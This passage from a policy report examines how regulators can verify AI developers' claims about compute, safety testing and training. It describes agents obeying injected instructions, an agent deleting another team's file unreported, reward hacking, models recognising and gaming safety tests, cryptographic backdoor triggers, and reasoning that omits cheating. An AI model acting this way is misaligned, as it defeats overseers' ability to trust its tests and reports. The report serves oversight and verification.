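| Training compute, from the first formula | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Together, these two modest changes cut the estimate by a factor of four. When an estimator assumes a fixed number of tokens per parameter, estimated compute grows with the square of the model's size, so overestimating the size by 44% roughly doubles the estimate. The new figures are still guesses. Nesov also points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

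Anthropic had corrected an outsider before, according to a note quoted in Willison (2025). The company told the note's writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3, and at V3's training speed per chip, $30 million buys about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's prices and chips may have been different, but the stated cost is consistent with a model below 10²⁶ FLOP.

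Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm from the models its statement that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the company gave no figure for any particular model. Providers usually benefit from being below a threshold, which is a reason for caution. But Anthropic has recommended since June that the American threshold for large developers be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says this might affect Anthropic more than most competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That makes it less likely that the company understated its compute to avoid regulation. Models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP may still fall under the EU's presumption of systemic risk, which applies above 10²⁵ FLOP.

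A lower threshold would cover more of the capable models for a while, but if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, better training methods would cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because the current one would include many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, that change would also have removed the presumption from some of the most capable models released in 2026.

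## Can safety testing and oversight during development be checked from the model?

A provider whose model exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold must normally test it and reduce risks that arise during development. Suppose a provider reports that in its March tests, the model refused 99% of 1,000 requests for help making nerve agents, and that a safety team with the power to stop training reviewed every stage of it.

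The provider claims that it ran the test, that the model refuses such requests, and that a team with real power supervised the training. A regulator can check whether the model refuses by sending it similar requests. If the model refuses 99% of those too, the regulator has good evidence about the model but very little about what happened in March. The provider might have built on another company's weights, inherited the refusals and never tested anything.

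Suppose 95% of the models whose providers tested them would pass the regulator's own test, and so would 80% of the untested ones. If the regulator starts with a 50% estimate that the provider did its testing, a pass should raise that estimate to only 54%, and a failure should lower it to 20%. A failure wouldn't prove that the provider skipped testing, because it may have run the test, seen the bad result and released the model anyway.

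### US government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models from Chinese developers and publishes the results. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025. Two of the findings concern safety:

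- With a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. It hid malicious instructions in the material they worked with. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow these instructions. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware, all in a simulated environment.

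The 94% figure would refute a claim that the model resists common jailbreaks. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek ran a similar test before release.

The announcement also quotes the US commerce secretary, who said the report showed that "American AI dominates". An agency whose minister wants a particular result should make its methods easy to check. CAISI's methods were easier to check in its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose them to suit the results. It ran the open weights on chips it rented itself, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, to make sure it had set the model up correctly.

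CAISI then combined the results with a method from school testing, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together:

probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 more points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus should succeed about three-quarters of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 to be about as capable as the two-month-old Opus 4.6, but CAISI found it closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5.

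The two models' scores on some of the benchmarks suggest where the disagreement comes from:

| Benchmark | Held out from developers? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | No | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | No | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | No | 46% | 32% |
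| PortBench (translating programs into another language) | Yes | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | Yes | 63% | 46% |

V4 did much worse than Opus on both held-out benchmarks. DeepSeek may have trained on questions from the public benchmarks, or on material very like them. But V4 also did much worse on the hacking exercises, which CAISI doesn't list as held out, so DeepSeek may instead have reported the benchmarks that suited its model. The gap is a reason to ask DeepSeek about its training data, but it isn't evidence of what was in that data.

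CAISI has also tested Moonshot's Kimi models, and found in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. The 2026 evaluations that NIST lists include those of V4, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3, the model at the centre of the distillation dispute. CAISI evaluated K3 jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. On 41 tasks involving the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and it helped "without pushback", according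 to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The agencies ran only some of their usual tests on K3 because of how it was hosted, which made their overall estimate less certain. Moonshot has since released the weights, so regulators and others can now test it more thoroughly. The agencies also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. This allowed a fair comparison of hacking ability, but the results don't show the safety of the products customers use.

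A regulator that repeats a test also has to check where the results came from and how the model got its answers. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 draws partly on results that Zhipu supplied, which are only as reliable as Zhipu. Agents may also find the answers online. In the records of its own tests on 40 hacking tasks, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had succeeded by using a solution from the web, and one for OpenAI's o3. A regulator should therefore read the records of successful attempts before it reports a score.

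### Comparing models by behaviour alone

Gray Swan, a private company, published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 78 model releases and 17 benchmarks, though few models have results on all 17. One benchmark measures "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which an agent had to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without telling anyone.

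The table shows the cheating rates of several models over 25 scenarios and how often attackers hijacked a model with instructions disguised as ordinary content. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports this hijacking rate for 15 different attacks. A dash means that neither Gray Swan's overview nor the press reports gave a figure.

| Model | Developer's country | Cheating | Hijacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
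| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | US | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | US | 4.1% | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | US | 8.0% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | US | 62.8% | – |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | US | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | US | – | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | China | – | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | US | – | 94.3% |

The developer's country is a poor substitute for testing the model. The four open-weight models in the cheating test scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists open models from Nvidia, Zhipu and Moonshot among the worst. But the two highest cheating rates and the highest hijacking rate all belong to American models, and two Google models differ by a factor of nearly eight.

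Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Keeping them private is harder with a closed model, because the tester has to send the items to the provider's servers, where the provider could record them. A regulator that tests an open-weight model on its own computers avoids this problem.

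A low cheating rate can result from very different training histories. One developer may have designed its training rewards carefully so that they never reinforced cheating. Another may have rewarded cheating by mistake for months, noticed it late, and fine-tuned the model to stop it. The second developer may have broken a rule on supervision during training, but the tracker could show the same low rate for both.

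### When a model recognises the test

Test scores are a good guide to a model's behaviour only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested Chinese models for this with a fictional scenario that threatens the model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months the Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to nearly matching American models, such as Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, which scored almost 80%. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

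A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but if it does, the error in the measured rate of harm can be large. Suppose a model would act harmfully in 10% of real cases of one kind of situation, but recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests, the regulator will see about 20 harmful actions instead of 100, and will estimate the rate at 2%.

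The regulator could correct for this by counting only the 200 tests that the model didn't recognise, but it would have to rely on the model's reasoning to mention every test it did recognise. A better check is to run the same scenario in several versions that vary in how much they look like a test, and see whether the behaviour changes. If harmful actions become more common as the scenario becomes more realistic, the original score overstated the model's safety.

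Even testers with complete records can find it hard to tell how a model interpreted its situation. In August 2026, AISI reported that models had engaged in hacking during tests in which it gave them internet access. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers weren't sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had treated them as part of a fictional test.

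A deceptive provider could also train a model to behave well only in tests. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Investigators caught the company by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to examine records of the model's ordinary use, but no single company has those records when people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

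### Planted behaviour that testing can't find

A provider can plant a backdoor in a model, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. This can hide the behaviour better than Volkswagen's emissions software did, because the model doesn't have to recognise tests in general. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that testing can't reveal some backdoors if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

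Their general construction uses a digital signature, the technique that software companies use to show that an update is genuine. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary model:

1. The model receives an input, such as a loan application.
2. The added part checks whether small details of the input, such as the last digits of some numbers, form a valid signature for the rest.
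3. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the ordinary answer.

A tester would have to forge a cryptographic signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the ordinary one. A billion random tests would almost certainly fail to do so. A regulator therefore can't tell from passed tests whether such a backdoor exists, however many it runs.

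Someone who has the weights might still notice the added check. But for some simpler kinds of model, the paper describes a backdoor that even an inspector with the architecture, weights and training data cannot detect. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. To rule this out, a regulator would have to control the source of the random numbers as well as check the data and code.

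The stronger proof covers classifiers built on randomly generated features and doesn't extend to large language models trained in the usual way. The paper also gives no reason to think that commercial models contain such backdoors. But it does rule out a general guarantee, so a regulator can't say that a model has no hidden behaviour just because it passed the tests.

### What access changes in a search for hidden behaviour

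Most hidden behaviour is probably easier to find than a backdoor protected by cryptography. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an investigator finds such behaviour with different kinds of access. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a particular country. For each behaviour they made four models, two trained on example conversations and two on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to admit the behaviour when asked, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

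The investigator was itself an AI agent, running on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each of the 56 models and then made ten guesses about what the hidden behaviour was. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools:

| What the investigator could do | Attempts that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Chat with the model and set its general instructions | 35.5% |
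| Also write the start of the model's answers, have it continue raw text, or have it write the user's side of a conversation (one of these at a time) | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three techniques, with another AI model generating many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat, and adjust the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change a model's internal activity helped only modestly. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, which consisted of models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations with the same concealment training. The best technique overall was to have the model continue many varied pieces of raw text.

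A regulator may still need the weights. The study classes raw-text continuation as "black-box" because it doesn't involve looking inside the model, but many commercial interfaces accept only messages in a chat format. Anyone with the weights can give the model any text, and this full control over the input may be the main advantage of having them for this kind of audit.

How the behaviour got into the model mattered more than the investigator's tools. Raw-text continuation with varied prompts succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two groups trained on documents. The overall figure of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% for models that had learned from conversations. A real model that learned a bad behaviour because training rewarded it might well be closer to these harder cases, since nobody would have trained it on a description of the behaviour.

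Some failures happened because the investigator didn't use a helpful tool enough or drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence it had, so a stronger model or a human expert would probably do better. But the test also favored the investigator, because every model had something to find. The results therefore don't measure how often it would wrongly flag a model that had no problem. Because the investigator gets ten guesses per model, a regulator would have to confirm each one with separate tests.

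An audit that finds a secret loyalty in a model doesn't show whether the provider planted it, missed it in the training data, or found it in testing and ignored it.

### Did the provider reward or penalise the model's written reasoning?

People who supervise a model's training can read its written reasoning for signs of cheating. How well this works can depend on whether training rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself. A provider may say that it scored only the answers during reinforcement learning.

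The claim matters because penalising the reasoning could make it less useful for supervision. Suppose a model solves a programming task by altering the test that checks its work, and writes in its reasoning that it is doing so. If the provider penalises that admission but still rewards the result, the model can earn the highest reward by altering the test without mentioning it. The provider may then see fewer admissions and wrongly conclude that the model has stopped altering tests.

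A regulator could look for this effect in the finished model by setting up tasks where cheating is easy to detect from the actions alone, then counting how often the reasoning mentions the cheating. If the model cheated 100 times and its reasoning mentioned it only 20 times, that would be good evidence that reading the reasoning is a poor way to supervise this model, which may be what the regulator most needs to know.

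An evaluator who sees only the finished model would have much weaker evidence about how the provider trained it. AISI found cheating in all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it studied in hacking tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, neither asking the models nor reading their reasoning revealed every case. The missed cases don't show that either company penalised the reasoning during training, because a model's written steps may leave out part of how it reached an answer even if nobody scored them. Rewarding only the answers can also change the reasoning indirectly, since the same weights produce both.

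A provider may truthfully say that it never penalised its model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning. The model could still have learned to leave such mentions out if the provider fine-tuned it on reasoning written by another company's model, and that company had penalised them.

To interpret the 20%, the regulator would need to know how often such omissions occur in models trained with and without a penalty on their reasoning. It could train one copy of an open-weight model each way and compare them, but the result might not apply to a model with different data and rewards. An earlier checkpoint of the suspect model would help more, though only the provider is likely to have it. If mentions of cheating had fallen sharply since that checkpoint while the cheating itself stayed constant, that would be suspicious.

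Testing the weights cannot always show whether a provider's scoring program read the model's reasoning during training. Suppose the program checks the reasoning for certain phrases and subtracts points when it finds them, but the phrases never occur. The weights are then the same as they would have been without the penalty, so no test of them could expose a false statement by the provider that the program never read the reasoning.

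The direct evidence is in the training record. An inspector can read the scoring code to see whether it received the model's reasoning or only the answer, and check the logs to confirm that the provider used that version throughout training. This would also reveal whether a provider had scored the model's whole output by mistake.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers who see unpublished material don't necessarily reach firm conclusions either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the risks from its own models, argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that their training was somewhat unlikely to have produced severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. One limitation the report lists is that the models may recognise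 tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on Anthropic's internal version, which contained examples that the public version left out. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

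The unpublished examples led them to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign regulator could have at least partly tested the models' capabilities itself, but it couldn't have learned about the monitoring from the models or the published report.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on the internal report alone, so they could judge whether its argument held up but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had run each test as described. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions changed during Anthropic's review of the text.

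METR had much more access for two documents it published on 5 November about whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so a regulator abroad can't check most of the basis for METR's conclusions.

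## Can a developer prove how it trained a model?

Upstage responded to the accusation of copying by disclosing its logs and checkpoints, but a company can write a log after the fact. A foreign regulator has more reason to believe a training record that would be hard to fake. A developer can publish a signed list of what went into the model, let someone repeat part of the training, supply a mathematical proof, or train on chips that generate evidence of what they computed. These methods differ in cost, in what they prove and in whom the regulator has to trust.

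### Signed lists of data, code and outputs

The least demanding method uses hashes, short codes computed from a file's exact bytes, to tie a training record to a released model. Changing a single letter of a file changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. An AI bill of materials lists the hashes of the datasets, training code, settings and finished weights, and a digital signature covers the whole list.

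*Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes software that checks such a list before an organisation uses a model. If the signatures are missing, the software quarantines the model until a person looks at it. This is a design, and its developers have not yet measured how well it works.

A developer can sign a false list, so *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) has the training platform sign it instead. The developer uploads its data, base model and settings. The platform runs the training, computes the hashes and signs the list, which anyone can check with the platform's public key. In tests, the system reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and added negligible running time.

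The main drawback for the developer is that the platform restricts what it can run. It can't run its own code, because that code could interfere with the record. The prototype accepts only a few approved kinds of job, such as sorting images into categories, and can't train a large language model. A leading AI company writes its own training software and runs it in its own data centres, so it would have to give an outsider a good deal of control. The regulator also has to trust whoever operates the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back one, though a regulator in another country might not find that reassuring.

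A platform's signature proves that certain files went in and a certain model came out, but it reveals little about what the files contained. Suppose the list of input files gives a hash for a large file called "licensed books". A publisher can't search the hash for its novels, but an inspector who later obtains the file can use the hash to confirm that it is the one listed.

### Repeating a sample of the steps

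A verifier can replay parts of the training to test whether the listed data produced the weights. The developer commits to its training steps, usually by publishing hashes of the weights before and after each step and of the batch of data used in it. The verifier then chooses some steps at random, obtains their weights and data, and repeats the calculation. If the developer trained on a pirated book but declared something else, the repeated step should produce different weights.

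Suppose the verifier checks each step with probability p, independently of the others, and always recognises a false step when it checks one. A false step then escapes with probability 1 − p, so

probability that k false steps all escape = (1 − p)ᵏ

If the verifier checks 1% of the steps, the results are:

| False steps | Probability that all of them escape |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 37% |
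| 500 | 0.7% |

A developer can therefore hide more forbidden data by putting it into fewer training steps. If each step uses 4 million tokens and a novel has about 130,000, one step can hold 30 novels. If the verifier repeats a random 1% of the steps, a developer that puts 30 pirated novels into one step has a 99% chance of escaping, but one that spreads them over 500 steps will almost certainly be caught. The developer would gain little from the single step, because a model retains little of a text it has seen once, but it would still have broken a rule against using the books. To catch that step 95% of the time, the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the training.

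The developer must commit to its training steps before it learns which ones the verifier will choose. It also must not be able to discard a failed run secretly and start again. If it could, a developer with 100 false steps would need fewer than three attempts on average to get a run that passed.

Rounding makes false steps harder to recognise. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the chip rounds away the 1, while subtracting first gives 1. A chip may add thousands of numbers in a different order each time, so an honest developer can fail to reproduce its own weights exactly.

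Developers can force a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that this adds 1.6% to 8.2% to training time for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight chips. But for one common way of splitting a model across chips, the available method of doing this cuts the speed of communication between them by 64% to 89%. The alternative is to accept small differences.

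### Early replay schemes

Proof-of-learning, a scheme from 2021, required the developer to save frequent checkpoints and the order of its data, so that a verifier could repeat the training between two checkpoints. Because the verifier accepted small differences due to rounding, researchers fabricated sequences of checkpoints that passed, using much less computation than real training. The forging argument, that different batches can produce nearly the same weights, relies on the same tolerance. Saving and moving so many checkpoints is also impractical for large models.

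Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's 2023 proof-of-training-data scheme reduced the computation needed for verification by checking for signs of memorisation. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so each checkpoint should do well on the data that the log lists immediately before it. This can confirm that the developer used the data it declared. But the declared data leaves the same signs even if the developer secretly adds other data. *Training Witnesses* reports that the scheme is poor at detecting such additions, which matter most to a regulator looking for pirated books.

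### How Training Witnesses works

*Training Witnesses*, published in September 2026, makes replay cheap enough to run throughout training. The system works alongside the developer's own software:

1. Before training, it records hashes of the starting weights and of the program that performs each training step. It also measures the program's size, since a developer could otherwise hide training data inside the program.
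2. Before each step, it records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the training method's other stored numbers, and hashes of the batch of data.
3. After the step, it records the new weights and stored numbers in the same way.
4. It uses a hash of everything recorded so far to draw a random number. In about 1% of steps, this number triggers a check, and the system repeats the step and compares the results.
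5. It signs the record, links it to the previous one and replaces the signing key, so that nobody can rewrite an earlier step.

The verifier reads the finished chain of records. It checks the signatures, confirms that each step started from the weights the previous step produced, and looks at the results of the repeated steps. It also compares the released weights with the fingerprints in the chain. The verifier doesn't need powerful chips, because the developer's own chips repeated the steps during training.

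The record includes a hash of every fixed-length run of tokens in the training data. A publisher can therefore hash a passage from one of its novels and look for the hash in the record. If the record is genuine, a missing hash shows that the developer didn't train on that exact passage, which is a much stronger result than any membership test can give. The search would miss a paraphrase, because its hashes would be different.

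The overhead was modest in the researchers' tests. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, trained on two chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. If the same slowdown applied to Olmo 3, its 56 days of training would become about 67. But Olmo 3 is 16 times as large and was trained on 1,024 chips, and the researchers tested no model larger than about two billion parameters.

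### Where Training Witnesses is weaker

The escape formula assumes that a check always recognises a false step, which isn't guaranteed here. To save time, the system doesn't record all the weights at each step. It combines them with a fixed set of random numbers and hashes the much shorter result, which serves as the fingerprint. A developer could in theory change the weights in a way that leaves the fingerprint the same. The mathematics ensures that such a change affects at least a certain number of weights, and each check also compares one weight chosen at random. For these changes,

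probability of catching a false step = p × share of the weights that changed

If a false step changes 1% of the weights without affecting the fingerprint, a 1% checking rate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching it, and there is a 95% chance that 500 such steps would all go undetected. This is a worst case. Ordinary training changes nearly every weight, which raises the chance of catching a false step to about 1%. The researchers also tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint, and the fingerprint revealed the changes in every altered model they report.

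A more serious weakness is that the program that repeats the steps and signs the records runs on the developer's own machines. The researchers disguise its code and assume this will make it hard for the developer to extract the signing keys or change how the program works. Cryptographers have repeatedly extracted keys from programs protected in similar ways. The disguise may be enough for a public leaderboard of research models, which is its intended use, but a regulator has less reason to rely on it when a large company could gain from breaking it. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace the disguise, but would be slower.

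The guarantees also depend on what the developer discloses:

| What the developer discloses | What the certificate can support |
| --- | --- |
| Weights, data and training method | Claims that data was used and claims that it was left out |
| Weights only | Protection against the use of undeclared data, such as test questions |
| Access through an interface only | Nothing |

The last row follows from how the system works, because a verifier without the weights can't tell whether the model behind the interface is the one in the record. A regulator already knows the most about the developers who disclose enough for the full guarantee.

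Another design repeats the steps away from the developer's machines. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that copy the traffic on a data centre's network. Inspectors would then repeat a random sample of the recorded work in a separate facility, cut off from outside networks. Several different machines would repeat the same calculation in case one is compromised. The regulator would no longer have to trust a disguised program, but someone it trusts would have to install and guard equipment in a foreign data centre.

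### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, the statement proved about training is usually that the developer obtained the final model by starting from a committed dataset and a random seed and applying the training method step by step. The developer can keep both the data and the weights secret. Such a proof covers every step, so a developer can't escape detection by cheating only on steps outside a 1% sample, as it could with replay.

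Most of the calculation in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, and each number in the result is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck lets a developer prove that such a sum is right without the verifier adding it up:

1. The developer commits to the numbers in the sum and states the total.
2. The verifier sends a random number, and the developer answers with a short formula that must agree with the total.
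3. Each exchange halves the number of terms, so a sum of 2ⁿ terms needs n exchanges.
4. At the end, the verifier checks a single value against the original commitment.

A developer that stated a wrong total would have to give a wrong formula at some point, and a wrong formula agrees with the right one at only a few of the possible random numbers. If each formula has degree d (the highest power in it) and the verifier chooses from F possible numbers, then

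probability that a false total passes ≤ n × d ÷ F

For a sum of about a billion terms, n is 30. With d = 2 and F ≈ 2²⁵⁴, the size used in one recent system, a false total passes with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵. Operations that are not sums of products need other methods, such as proving that each input appears with its output in an agreed table.

The regulator has to trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, but not the developer, a platform or a chip manufacturer. Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less. Producing one takes so much computation that nobody has done it for the full training of a large language model.

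*zkDL* (2023), which its developers presented as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, handled networks with tens of millions of parameters. Later systems reached billions by proving only a small part of the work. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also ties the proof to a list of data sources and licences, and to limits on how much the developer may use from each source. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that the finished model reaches a claimed score on data the auditor chooses.

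| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step on one example | 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 seconds for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA steps that follow a declared data policy | Not reported | 17–31 seconds per step |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The finished model's score on chosen data | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for a 512-token text |

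The last two columns come partly from a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. They warn that the times are not directly comparable because the systems use different hardware and settings.

*zkLLMPoT* takes little compute partly because it doesn't cover training. The private training data isn't part of the statement it proves, so a developer could train on pirated books and still produce a valid proof. It would help a regulator enforce a rule about the model itself when the weights are secret, but it can't verify compliance with a rule about how the model was trained.

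According to Xia and colleagues, proving a LoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per proof, proving 10,000 steps would take one chip 29 days, not counting the commitments. That might be acceptable for a medical chatbot fine-tuned on a few thousand patient letters. At the same ratio, proving Olmo 3's 56-day training run would take the cluster that trained it about 150 years. Memory is also a limit. In Xia and colleagues' tests, one LoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model with a 2,048-token text needed more than a chip's 40 gigabytes of memory, but fit on a chip with 80. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, conclude that verifiable training lags "far behind" what the most advanced models would require.

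Existing proofs also describe a slightly different calculation from the one AI chips normally do. The chips round numbers, but cryptographic proofs use exact whole numbers, so developers convert the model to a format that works with the proof, which can change the model's results slightly. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs don't hide the training method, which is often a trade secret, because the verifier needs it to check the proof.

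### A plan for proving large training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid most of these problems by combining proofs with replay. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and model design before training, and to intermediate results at every step. An auditor would later choose some steps for the developer to repeat on its own chips. The developer would then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the results match its commitments, without revealing data or weights. The proof would check the rounded calculations that the chips actually did.

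A developer could invent a consistent set of commitments for a training run that never took place. The plan therefore includes an independent device that records a hash of the traffic between the machines in the data centre. The developer can't match those hashes unless it carried out the training run it claims.

This kind of proof could also enforce a rule during training, for example by showing that total compute is still below a legal threshold. It would give a regulator better evidence of how much compute was used than the finished weights can.

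For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the extra work during training would add 2% to 10% to the cost, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of that would be spent on making the calculations repeatable. The developer would also need 81 terabytes of storage to keep the weights from the latest 100 steps, a modest amount for a large data centre.

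These are estimates for a system that nobody has built, and the 2% to 10% doesn't include producing the proofs. The researchers expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. The plan doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts such as DeepSeek-V3, reinforcement learning, or training across several data centres, so it leaves out much of how companies build leading models today. Because the auditor checks only a sample of steps, a developer could still hide a few false ones.

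### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor hashes the program, runs it, and signs a statement about what it ran, called an attestation, using a key that the manufacturer controls or certifies. If the program also hashes the training data and the finished weights, the attestation can link the program, the data, and the weights.

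This is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the processor only has to do the ordinary calculation and sign the result. Researchers have already built several such systems. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe AICert, which ties the training settings, dataset hashes and finished weights to a security chip's record of how the computer started up, and Atlas, which uses a protected mode of Intel processors to log a model's training and later use. They note that these systems add cost and depend on particular hardware, and that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from the protected areas.

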